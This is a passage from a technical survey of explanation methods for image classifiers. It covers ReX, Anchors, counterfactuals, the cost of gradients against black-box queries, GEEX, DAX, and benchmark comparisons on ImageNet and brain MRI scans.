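The model may also give the sufficient set the original label with very little confidence. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a model labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but gave the sufficient set the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. Someone who sees only the labels cannot tell the two outputs apart.

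Like RISE and LIME, ReX assumes that it can mask each part of an input independently of the rest. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening accept this assumption for photographs but warn that it does not hold for tables or for spectral data, such as measurements of light at many wavelengths.

### Anchors: rules that hold across many backgrounds

An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the model's label across many altered versions of an input, rather than against a single masked background. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a model that labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. The anchor is the words "not" and "bad". When both are present, the model nearly always predicts "positive", even if the other words change.

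Two numbers describe a rule A for an input x:

- **Precision** is the probability that the model gives an altered input the same label as x, provided that the altered input satisfies A.
- **Coverage** is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy A.

The tool looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each stage. To estimate precision, it queries the model with randomly altered inputs and checks only whether the label stays the same, using more queries where two candidates are hard to separate.

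Suppose the altered inputs to the three-input model have a, b and c each set to 0 or 1 at random. The empty rule has a precision of 75%, since six of the eight combinations give "yes". The rules "a = 1" and "b = 1" each have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. If the values were instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the empty rule's precision would rise to about 94%. Anchors therefore depend on how the user generates altered inputs, much as sufficient sets depend on the masking value.

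Ribeiro and colleagues kept some superpixels of a photograph and covered the rest with another picture. A classifier still labelled some bizarre composites "beagle" with high confidence, including a dog's face on a human body. Chockler and colleagues argue that explanations of images are much less intuitive when the chosen pixels must produce the same label whatever surrounds them.

The main advantage of a rule is that people can tell when it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with some training in machine learning to predict a model's outputs on new cases, or to answer "I don't know". After they saw one anchor, 93% to 100% of their predictions were correct, depending on the task. After one LIME explanation, 57.5% to 98% were correct. They also made fewer predictions with anchors. On income data, they attempted 43% of cases with anchors, compared with 89% with LIME.

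Anchors work less well for borderline cases. One person's record had 12 entries, and the model gave a probability of 0.57 that the person earned more than $50,000. The anchor needed nine of the 12 entries, so it applied to few other people.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) consider the ideal counterfactual to be the closest alternative input with the desired result. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have led to approval.

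For the three-input model at a = b = c = 1, the closest input with the label "no" has a = 0, b just below 0.5 and c = 1. The change in a is about twice the change in b, which matches the ratio of their weights in the formula. A tool that sees only labels can therefore detect the difference in weights if it tries values between 0 and 1.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, because the closest may involve something a person cannot change. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves an applicant's race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, although the decision does depend on race if changing it changes the decision.

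Finding the smallest change to a photograph that alters its predicted label is difficult. The usual methods use the gradient and often find changes that people can barely see. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) rejects such changes as explanations for that reason. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid both the gradient and barely visible changes by using the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their method needs only images and the classifier's predictions, and redraws the picture with features that the classifier associates with another class.

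Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generator to make the new picture explains one black box with another, since the picture may reflect the generator's behaviour as well as the classifier's. They focused on scans that a classifier had labelled "no tumour". Masking suits these poorly because hiding parts of a scan cannot show what the classifier failed to detect.

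The method takes a scan, finds the most similar one with the label "tumour", and uses ReX to extract the pixels that explain that label. It then shifts a small patch of the first scan towards the values of those pixels, step by step, until the label changes. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger patch. With complete explanations, the method changed the label for 85% of 560 brain images and 67% of 277 skin images within set limits on how different the picture could look. On the skin images, generator-based methods succeeded more often when the researchers allowed larger changes.

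The altered scan does not have to look like a real tumour. If a medically meaningless change produces the label "tumour", the researchers count that as a discovery about the classifier. The method needs no scores or gradients, but it needs a collection of similar scans that the classifier has labelled "tumour". An outsider may find these scans harder to get than the labels.

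## Why the gradient divides the tools, and what replaces it

RISE queries a model 4,000 to 8,000 times to make one blurry importance map of a photograph. Integrated Gradients can give every pixel its own attribution with about 50 backward passes, because each pass returns far more information than a query. For a given class, a query returns only the score, while a backward pass returns a number for every input value, or 150,528 numbers for a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. A backward pass takes only a few times as much computation as a query.

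### What a backward pass costs

Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved a limit on this cost for any function that a computer calculates by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. If every operation counts equally, then

cost of S and its whole gradient ≤ 4 × cost of S alone.

If only multiplications and divisions count, the limit is 3 instead of 4. The number of inputs does not appear in either limit.

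A single multiplication shows where these numbers come from. Suppose one step of the model computes u = v × w, and the backward pass has already found that the score changes at rate r with respect to u. The score then changes at rate r × w with respect to v and r × v with respect to w. So one multiplication in the forward run requires two more in the backward pass, for a total of three. If v also feeds another step of the model, the backward pass has to add the rates from both steps, which is a fourth operation. Each step of the forward run adds a small, fixed amount of extra work, however many inputs the model has.

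Neural networks also use functions that the theorem does not cover, such as exponentials. Kakade's lecture notes, *Auto-Differentiation and Computation Graphs*, give a version that includes them, with a factor of 5. The rule max(0, x) needs separate treatment because it has a corner at zero, where the slope is undefined. Kakade and Lee (2018) proved in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* that software can handle many functions with corners correctly within a factor of 6. They also found that two widely used libraries, TensorFlow and PyTorch, gave wrong results for some simple examples. In practice the factor is often lower than these limits. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* gives 2 to 3 as typical, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5.

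Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls this the cheap gradient principle and says that people in several fields discovered it independently from the 1960s onwards. He rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague asked for an example of a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much work as the function itself. Griewank also quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe, who complained in 1982 about the common belief that computing a function of n variables and its gradient takes about n + 1 times as much work as computing the function alone. Wolfe said this is true only for someone who estimates the gradient from differences between function values, and that the usual ratio is 1.5.

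The principle applies to one output at a time. Griewank points out that the computation required generally grows with the number of outputs, so the gradients of all the scores of a 1,000-class classifier could require up to 1,000 times as much as the gradient of one. This rarely matters for explanation tools, which usually explain one class.

### One query per input value

A person who can only query the model is in the position Wolfe described. The standard method, forward finite differences, changes one input value at a time:

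∂S/∂x_i ≈ (S(x + σe_i) − S(x)) / σ,

where σ is a small step and x + σe_i is the input with σ added to its i-th value only. Each entry of the gradient needs a query of its own, and all of them share the query at x, so a gradient with n entries takes n + 1 queries.

| Calculation | Three-input model | Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by backward pass | 1 backward pass | 1 backward pass |
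| Gradient, by finite differences | 4 queries | 150,529 queries |
| Integrated Gradients with 50 points, by backward passes | 50 backward passes | 50 backward passes |
| Integrated Gradients with 50 points, by finite differences | 200 queries | 7,526,450 queries |

The lack of a gradient is a minor inconvenience for the three-input model, S = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2a − b). But a service that answered 100 queries a second would need about 21 hours to produce one explanation for the photograph. Skipping some of the queries would leave the entries for those inputs unknown.

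Queries also have limited precision. Suppose a service rounds its scores to two decimal places. At a = b = 0.2 the three-input model scores 0.6, and the true rate for a is 2. Raising a by 0.001 gives 0.602, which the service returns as 0.60, so the estimated rate is 0. Raising a by 0.003 gives 0.606, which the service returns as 0.61, so the estimated rate is about 3.3. Raising a by 0.1 gives 0.80, so the estimated rate is 2, which is correct.

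Larger steps don't always help, because the gradient may change along the way. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, give a limit on the total error for smooth functions:

error ≤ √n × (Lσ/2 + 2ε/σ).

Here L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and ε is the largest error in a score, such as 0.005 when scores are rounded to two decimal places. A larger step increases the first term and reduces the second. The limit is lowest at σ = 2√(ε/L), but a user who sees only outputs would also have to estimate L.

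### Why random directions do not avoid the cost

It may seem wasteful to change one input at a time. A random-direction estimate changes all the inputs together, each by a random amount, and needs only two queries:

estimate = v × (S(x + μv) − S(x)) / μ,

where v is a list of random numbers, one for each input, and μ is a small step. The fraction is a single number, the rate at which the score changes in the direction v. The formula multiplies it by each entry of v to get an estimate of the whole gradient.

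In the three-input model at a = b = c = 0.2, the true gradient is (2, 1, 0). If each entry of v is 1 or −1 at random, there are eight directions, but opposite directions give the same estimate. That leaves four cases:

| Direction v | Rate of change of S | Estimated gradient | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (3, 3, 3) | 14 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 3 | (3, 3, −3) | 14 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 1 | (1, −1, 1) | 6 |
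| (1, −1, −1) | 1 | (1, −1, −1) | 6 |
| Average | | (2, 1, 0) | 10 |

The average is exact, but each individual estimate is poor. Even c, which has no effect, gets an attribution as large as any other input's. The two queries measure only the combined effect of all the inputs, and the formula assigns it to each of them. Each input's entry therefore contains its own effect plus noise from every other input, so the noise grows with the number of inputs.

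Ma and Huang (2025), in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, show that with very small steps the average squared error of one estimate is about

(n − 1) × (length of the gradient)².

For the three-input model this is 2 × 5 = 10, as in the table. Ma and Huang designed estimates that remove the bias caused by steps of finite size, but this random error remains. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) shows that this error is the lowest possible for a two-query estimate of this form whose average is correct, so choosing different random directions would not reduce it.

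Averaging over N independent directions divides the squared error by N, so the typical error is √((n − 1)/N) times the gradient's length. With 5,000 directions, the error for the 224-by-224-pixel photograph is about 5.5 times the gradient's length. Reducing it to a tenth of that length would take about 15 million directions, far more than the 150,529 queries that finite differences need. Berahas and colleagues likewise conclude that matching the accuracy of finite differences takes at least about n random directions, and usually several times as many.

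### Regions instead of pixels

Black-box tools need fewer queries because they estimate fewer numbers. RISE makes its masks from a grid of 49 cells, and LIME usually divides a photograph into a few dozen superpixels. With 49 unknowns and 4,000 directions, the formula above gives an error of about 11% of the gradient. The formula is only a rough guide here, since RISE and LIME hide whole regions instead of taking small steps, but it shows why a few thousand queries can be enough for regions and far too few for separate pixels.

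The resulting map is coarse, and *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) identifies a further problem with LIME's superpixels. Segmentation programs cut a picture along its edges, which classifiers often use as evidence. The two sides of an edge may then end up in different superpixels, so LIME may miss part of the evidence. RISE avoids this problem because its masks don't depend on the picture's contents.

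ReX gets finer detail by subdividing only the parts of the image that matter to the label. This works well when the evidence is concentrated in a small area, but the search can skip little when the evidence consists of many weak contributions spread across the image.

### Models with no useful gradient

Some models have no useful gradient, even for their owners. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 30,000, and then returns a fixed number. A slight change in income usually crosses no threshold, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. At a threshold, the score jumps and the gradient does not exist. The owner therefore can't use Integrated Gradients, despite being able to read every test in every tree.

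If a model returns only rounded scores or labels, its output has the same stepped shape as a tree ensemble's, although the model itself may have a usable gradient. Its owner could then release that gradient, whereas a tree ensemble has no useful gradient to release.

One remedy is to make larger random changes and average the results, which turns the steps into a slope. In the three-input model at a = b = c = 0.2, the label is "yes", and slight changes do not affect it. But if a user adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each input, about 81% of the altered copies get "yes". That share changes smoothly with the inputs, and its gradient is about (4.8, 2.4, 0), which correctly shows that a has twice the weight of b and that c has none. As with SmoothGrad, averaging helps only if the noise is wide enough to reach inputs where the output changes.

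### GEEX: Integrated Gradients from queries

GEEX, which Cai and Wunder introduced in 2024, estimates Integrated Gradients from the model's scores alone. It makes random changes along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

Cai and Wunder draw the altered copies from a search distribution, in this case a normal distribution centred on the current point with standard deviation σ. For each copy, the tool multiplies the score by the noise it added to each input and divides by σ². If raising an input tends to raise the score, copies with positive noise in that input have higher scores on average, so the average product is positive. As the number of copies grows, the average approaches the gradient of the smoothed score. The tool also uses each noise pattern with its sign reversed, which is called mirror sampling. Subtracting one copy's score from the other's cancels the part they share,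 which would otherwise add to the random error.

The obvious way to continue would be to choose, say, 50 points on the path and estimate a gradient at each. With a fixed number of queries, however, more points would mean fewer queries for each point. Cai and Wunder avoid this choice by picking a new random point on the path for every noise pattern:

GEEX_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (1/N) × Σ S(x′ + α_j(x − x′) + ε_j) × ε_ji / σ², where the sum runs over j = 1, …, N.

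Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, α_j is a random fraction of the path, ε_j is the j-th noise pattern and ε_ji is its value for input i. The gradient is usually similar at neighbouring points, so a query at one point also helps estimate the gradient at points nearby. For the three-input model with a baseline of zeros and narrow noise, the result approaches 2/3 for a, 1/3 for b and 0 for c as N grows, matching Integrated Gradients.

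The noise patterns don't depend on the photograph, so the tool can generate them once and reuse them. Cai and Wunder prove that GEEX satisfies completeness and the other main axioms of Integrated Gradients, but only in the limit of many queries. They describe the tool as applicable in principle to any model, but their proofs require the score to have a gradient, so the guarantees don't extend to a tree ensemble.

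They tested GEEX with 5,000 queries per image on a small network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits and on Inception V3, a much larger classifier of photographs. Their version of the deletion test measured the average fractional fall in the model's confidence, so a higher number is better. They replaced the removed pixels with either random values or the baseline, which was black for digits and a blurred copy of the image for photographs.

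| Tool | MNIST, baseline replacement | Inception V3, baseline replacement | Inception V3, random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | 0.910 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Estimated gradient at the input only | 0.883 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Random order | 0.309 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

The number of inputs accounts for most of the difference between MNIST and Inception V3. An MNIST digit is a 28 by 28 greyscale image with 784 input values, so 5,000 queries provide more than six per value. Inception V3 takes 299 by 299 colour photographs with 268,203 input values, so the same number of queries provides only one for every 54 values. By the earlier formula, the random error relative to the gradient would be about 18 times as large for the photographs as for the digits. Cai and Wunder also attribute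 the gap to this error, and they show that the score for Inception V3 moves towards that of Integrated Gradients with more queries.

GEEX still beat RISE and LIME on the photographs, partly because it blurs the noise for large images, so that neighbouring pixels change together and there are fewer separate quantities to estimate. Cai and Wunder acknowledge that this violates the assumption of independent noise on which their proofs depend. A noisy map can also do well in this test if enough of the relevant pixels rank near the top.

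On MNIST, GEEX beat Integrated Gradients, the method it estimates, by only 0.003. According to Cai and Wunder, this is because Integrated Gradients used exact gradients at relatively few points on the path, while the queries of GEEX were spread densely along it. The noise may also have helped, as it does in SmoothGrad. The small margin shows that the two tools order the pixels of small images about equally well, and it does not mean that estimated gradients are more accurate than exact ones.

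When the baseline replaced the removed pixels on Inception V3, the gradient estimated without a path did worse than random order, as did SmoothGrad, which uses true gradients. Cai and Wunder attribute this to saturation, so someone who estimates the gradient from queries needs the path as much as someone who has the true gradient.

### A substitute whose gradient is available

Another approach is to train a second model and use its gradient. A user sends many inputs to the original, records the scores and trains a copy, often called a student, to reproduce them. Because the user owns the copy, they can run backward passes through it without querying the original again. If the copy reproduces the scores well for all kinds of photographs, the user can explain any number of them with Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients. LIME is a modest example of the same approach, since its weighted sum is a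 copy that only has to work near one input.

The main objection is that the explanation may describe the copy and not the original. In the three-input model, suppose c equals a in every record that the user sends. A copy could then learn

S = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c).

The copy agrees with the original on every such record, because a + c equals 2a. But with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, Integrated Gradients gives a, b and c a third of the credit each in the copy, although c has no effect in the original. More records of the same kind would never reveal the mistake, but one query that changes only c would. At a = b = 0.2 and c = 0, the original scores 0.6 and the copy scores 0.4. A test of agreement therefore has to include altered inputs like those the explanation tool will use.

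Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, train a network to produce the explanations themselves. Their Explainer takes a photograph and returns a mask for every class in a single forward pass. Its training rewards masks with four properties:

- The classifier still recognises the right classes from the visible part.
- The classifier finds no useful evidence in the hidden part.
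- The visible area is small.
- The mask is smooth.

Training the Explainer requires a backward pass through the original classifier, even though the paper's title calls the results "black box attributions". Whoever trains it needs the classifier's gradient, but users of the finished Explainer do not. The classifier's owner could therefore train an Explainer privately and release it.

The Explainer also learns from the true labels of the training images instead of the classifier's predictions. Stalder and colleagues chose this partly to get useful masks for objects that the classifier misses, and they assume the classifier is very accurate on its training images. When the classifier is wrong, the Explainer may mark an object that the classifier did not use.

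### DAX: learning a mask and a student together

DAX, from the Indian Institute of Science, combines a student with a network that produces masks, and it needs only scores from the original model. Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach*, train both networks from scratch for each photograph:

1. Divide the photograph into segments and make 6,000 copies, each with a random selection of segments hidden.
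2. Query the original model for the class score of each copy.
3. Use the mask network to give every pixel of a copy a value between 0 and 1, and multiply the copy by this mask.
4. Have the student predict the original model's score from the masked copy.
5. Adjust both networks until the predictions match the recorded scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the photograph. A further term in training discourages the mask from simply leaving everything visible.
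6. Run the mask network on the photograph to get the heat map, and discard the student.

The student is needed because training the mask network requires a gradient, which the original model does not supply. Both networks have only a few layers, and the masks settle within ten passes through the copies. The Indian Institute of Science's *Opening the Black Box without Gradients* describes the goal as finding the parts of the input needed to preserve the model's decision.

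Every query hides or shows whole segments, so the scores contain no information about which pixels within a segment matter. As with a and c in the example above, the original model's responses cannot be used to separate the effects of inputs that always change together. Bhattacharya and colleagues present the pixel-level masks as an advantage over LIME, but any detail in them finer than a segment must come from the two small networks and the patterns those networks learn easily.

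A check on copies that the student has not seen would share this blind spot if those copies also hid whole segments. A stronger check applies the finished map to the original model. Bhattacharya and colleagues did this with a deletion test on two classifiers, ResNet-101 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Lower scores are better here:

| Tool | Deletion score, ResNet-101 | Deletion score, ViT-B/16 | Overlap with object outlines, ResNet-101 | Overlap with object outlines, ViT-B/16 |
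|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAX with segments from SAM | 0.298 | 0.302 | 36.9% | 34.1% |
| DAX with ordinary segments | 0.309 | 0.315 | 34.7% | 32.5% |
| RISE | 0.323 | 0.332 | 33.7% | 31.1% |
| LIME | 0.335 | 0.340 | 29.2% | 26.8% |

The deletion scores are good evidence that DAX's maps fit the original models at least as well as those of RISE and LIME. The overlap scores, which compare the maps with outlines people drew, are weaker evidence. Segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects in pictures, may raise these scores simply because they follow the outlines of objects.

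The researchers also applied RISE to the student. The average overlap was 31.6% for ResNet-101 and 31.3% for the transformer, close to the 33.7% and 31.1% that RISE achieved on the original models. These results are consistent with the student resembling the original, but two maps can overlap equally well with an outline and still mark different pixels.

Chockler and colleagues contrast LIME, which relies on a locally trained model, with ReX, which checks its explanation against the original model. Users of a substitute model can run the same check with a single query by keeping only the pixels ranked highest in the map, hiding the rest and sending the result to the original model. If the label changes, those pixels are not enough to produce it in the original model, even if they are enough in the substitute.

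## Whether more access gives better explanations

Grad-CAM uses a layer of the model, Integrated Gradients uses gradients and RISE uses only scores. Several research groups have run tools of these different kinds on the same models, and the quality of the explanations did not follow the level of access. The results depended heavily on how each group measured quality and set up the tools.

### Nine tools on the same photographs

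Chockler and colleagues compared nine tools on the CNN ResNet50, using default settings. They also ran eight of the tools on a vision transformer (ViT) and a CNN called ConvNext. Their software for the ninth, LRP, did not run on these two networks. The photographs came from ImageNet, VOC2012, ECSSD and "Photobombing", a set of ImageNet pictures on which the researchers had pasted patches that did not change the label.

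Their main measure was how much of an image a tool needs to recover the label. For each heat map, they started from a fully masked image and restored pixels in order of importance until the original label returned. A smaller share is better. These are the averages for ImageNet:

| Tool | Kind | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | Black-box | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | White-box | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
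| LIME | Black-box | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | Black-box | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| NoiseTunnel (Integrated Gradients on noisy copies) | Grey-box | 18.5% | 39.0% | 11.2% |
| LRP | White-box | 27.5% | – | – |
| GradientSHAP | Grey-box | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | Grey-box | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | Black-box | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX needed the smallest share in all 12 combinations of network and image collection. ReX's black-box access does not explain this result, since KernelSHAP has the same access and came last on both CNNs. Being able to read a layer helps only if the tool suits the network. Grad-CAM was a close second on the CNNs but last on the transformer, which lacks the feature maps Grad-CAM was designed for.

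Results vary widely around the averages. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM's standard deviation was 8.4 percentage points, more than its average of 4.9%, so a minority of poor maps probably accounts for much of its gap from ReX.

The tools with more access were faster. On one graphics processor, Grad-CAM took barely longer than a single run of the model. The other gradient-based tools took about 3 seconds per map, ReX and LIME about 4, and RISE about 10. Finding the smallest set of pixels took extra time, bringing the totals to about 6 seconds for ReX and 4 for Grad-CAM. Chockler and colleagues conclude that there is little trade-off between quality and computation. That is reasonable for someone who runs the model on their own hardware, but the difference between one run and thousands would be much larger for someone who pays a remote service for every query.

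### What the size measure favours

Chockler and colleagues built ReX, and their main measure repeats ReX's last step, so it tests something close to what ReX is designed to do well. They defend the measure by citing their definition of an explanation, but the other tools were not designed to find a minimal set of pixels.

Integrated Gradients, for example, divides a score among individual pixels. Its highest attributions may be scattered over an object, and a classifier may not recognise the object from isolated pixels even if each attribution is correct. The NoiseTunnel result fits this reading, since smoothing the map reduced the share needed on ResNet50 from 40.6% to 18.5% with the same kind of access.

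The Photobombing pictures provide a different check, because a good explanation should mostly avoid the pasted patches. On ResNet50, 97% of the pixels in ReX's explanations lay outside the patches. KernelSHAP came second with 92%, despite doing badly on size, and Grad-CAM scored 85%. High percentages on this test are only weak evidence of quality, because a map that marks pixels all over a picture will mostly miss a small patch by chance.

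The insertion scores do not depend on ReX's stopping rule. Chockler and colleagues divided each image's insertion and deletion scores by the model's confidence in the whole image. An insertion score can therefore exceed 1, if the model is more confident before the least helpful pixels return. For ImageNet, the averages were:

| Tool | Insertion, ResNet50 (higher is better) | Insertion, ViT | Deletion, ResNet50 (lower is usually better) | Deletion, ViT |
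|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| RISE | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| NoiseTunnel | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

ReX had the best insertion scores on ResNet50, but LIME beat it on the transformer for all four image collections. The deletion scores almost reverse the ranking. GradientSHAP had the lowest deletion score in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and collection, and NoiseTunnel had the lowest in the other.

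### The dispute over deletion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced the deletion test, treat a low score as a sign of a good map. Chockler and colleagues reject this because it assumes that an image contains only one explanation for its label. In their example, a starfish photograph, ReX found four separate sets of pixels that were each enough for the label. The insertion score was 0.97, which is good, but the deletion score was 0.32, because the label did not change until the test had damaged all four sets. A bison photograph with a single important region had a deletion score of 0.1.

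A model with four inputs shows how the two tests can conflict. Suppose its score is 1 when p and q are both visible or when r and s are both visible, and 0 otherwise. With straight lines between the recorded scores, two possible rankings give these results:

| Ranking, most important first | Insertion score | Deletion score | Share needed to recover the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r, s | 0.625 | 0.625 | 50% |
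| p, r, q, s | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% |

The first ranking completes one pair before starting the other, so it does better on insertion and size. The second breaks both pairs early and does better on deletion. All four inputs play the same role in the model, so a tool can correctly give each a quarter of the credit, but its test scores would then depend on how the software broke the tie.

This supports the objection to reading every high deletion score as a fault. The deletion test is still meaningful, though, because some users want to know which pixels must be present for the label to stay the same. Insertion and size measure whether the top pixels are sufficient for the label, while deletion is closer to measuring whether they are necessary.

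Another weakness of deletion is that removing scattered pixels can confuse a classifier wherever they are. In Cai and Wunder's tests of GEEX, replacing pixels of photographs with random values in a random order reduced the model's confidence by about 74% on average. A tool with scattered attributions may benefit from this.

Cai and Wunder found that Integrated Gradients beat RISE and LIME on ImageNet photographs. Chockler and colleagues' results agree on the same kind of test, with Integrated Gradients getting better deletion scores than RISE and LIME in all 12 combinations they tried. The ranking by size differs mostly because it reflects a different idea of what a good explanation should do.

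GEEX is a cleaner test of whether access to gradients helps, because it uses queries to estimate what Integrated Gradients computes from gradients. It did worse than Integrated Gradients only on large photographs, so the advantage of gradients there was greater precision for the same amount of computation.

### Default and tuned settings

Default settings are convenient for a comparison, but they may suit some tools better than others. *Playing the Network Backward* gave each tool with adjustable settings a search on 50 ImageNet photographs before testing it on 565 others. Its results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, include these:

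| Tool | Kind | Map inside the object's outline (higher is better) | Confidence while removing the top 20% of pixels (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | White-box | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| LRP-γ, another form of LRP | White-box | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | Grey-box | 0.517 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| KernelSHAP | Black-box | 0.565 | 7.50 | 6.71 |
| Plain gradient | Grey-box | 0.411 | 8.08 | 0.02 |

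Here the white-box tools did clearly better on both measures of quality and were much faster than KernelSHAP. A new method from the same researchers reached 0.711 on the first measure, but LRP was still better on the second. The comparison did not include ReX, so it cannot show whether a different black-box tool would have matched the white-box tools.

KernelSHAP also did much better than its poor results in the other comparison would suggest. With 80 superpixels and 2,208 queries, it placed the highest value inside the object's outline for 96% of the photographs, more often than any other tool. The test favoured KernelSHAP, because all the pixels in a superpixel have the same value and only one of them had to lie inside the outline. When the researchers instead picked one pixel at random from the highest-valued region, KernelSHAP no longer did best. Even so, the results indicate that black-box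 access alone probably doesn't explain its failure elsewhere.

### Brain scans

In medical imaging, researchers can compare a heat map with a specialist's marking of the disease. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) tested five tools on a ResNet50-based classifier that detects tumours in brain MRI scans. The scans came from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Of the 1,370 image slices that showed a tumour, the researchers left out 118 in which the classifier had missed it.

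They compared each explanation with a radiologist's outline of the tumour, using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in the explanation + pixels in the outline).

The Dice coefficient is 1 when the two areas match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. A second measure averages the Dice coefficient with measures of how close the areas are and how similar in size. The researchers also counted the separate areas in each explanation, since a doctor would have to check every one.

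| Tool | Dice coefficient | Combined measure | Separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.41 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 0.33 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.6 |

Grad-CAM often found the tumour but also highlighted small, isolated areas elsewhere in the head. LIME's superpixels did not follow the anatomy, and LIME filled hidden areas with their average brightness, which changes such uniform images very little. SHAP sometimes returned an empty map, and its results depended on how strongly it blurred the hidden areas.

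RISE tended to mark either the front of the head or most of the image. Its masks hid only about 10% of each scan, so 77% of the altered scans kept their label and gave little information about which parts mattered. The masks also almost never covered the front of the head, so it stayed visible in nearly all the successful queries. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a different procedure, in which each cell of the grid has a 50% chance of being hidden. RISE's low score is therefore good evidence against using these settings on brain scans, but not against the tool in general.

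Hana Chockler and David Kelly, who developed ReX, also co-wrote this comparison. Blake and colleagues used one collection of scans and left every setting except the number of queries at its default, and they say that other collections are needed to confirm the results.

The radiologist's outline also shows where the tumour is, not what the classifier used. Blake and colleagues noticed that the classifier seemed to treat eyeballs as signs of cancer. If so, an accurate map would mark the eyeballs and score lower for it. The scores are therefore more useful to someone who wants help finding tumours than to someone looking for faults in the classifier.

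### Models whose rules are known

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing tools on a model whose workings they know. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) trained networks to calculate logical formulas such as "x and (y or z)", which they did with 100% accuracy. Each network had 12 inputs, and its formula used between three and ten of them. The researchers generated ten random formulas of each size. They compared each tool's attributions with the inputs' true responsibilities, using a distance measure that is 0 for a perfect match.

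For formulas with ten inputs, including some in which changing an input to "true" can make the result false, the average distances were:

| Tool | Kind | Distance from true responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX, a version of ReX for tables | Black-box | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | Grey-box | 0.105 |
| Plain gradient | Grey-box | 0.122 |
| Sampled Shapley values | Black-box | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | Black-box | 0.303 |

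The gradient tools did better than the two Shapley-based tools, but B-ReX, which uses no gradient, did best. The researchers running the test had again developed the winning tool. They judged the tools by responsibility, the quantity B-ReX tries to estimate, and a different standard could change the ranking.

A model's formula shows which inputs it uses, but not how to divide the credit among them. For the formula "x and (y or z)" with all three inputs true, the older definition of responsibility used in this test gives x a value of 1, and y and z a value of 1/2 each, because changing y alters the result only if z changes as well. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The exact Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so a tool that calculated them perfectly would lose points.

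The test that Matuszek and colleagues ran on hand-built molecule networks avoids this difficulty because it checks only whether a tool ranks the atoms a network uses above the others. When the output levelled off at 1, a black-box tool that samples Shapley values scored 0.989, just behind Integrated Gradients at 0.999. With the other form of output, the black-box tool was slightly ahead, at 0.987 to 0.971. Because it was slow, the researchers tested it on at most 100 molecules with each pattern, while the full test set allowed up to 10,000.

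PGExplainer, which reads the network's final activations, averaged only 0.536, where random ranking would score 0.5. Many atoms had final activations of zero whether or not they belonged to the pattern, so the tool could not distinguish them. This white-box tool did worse than a black-box one because the information it needed was in earlier layers.

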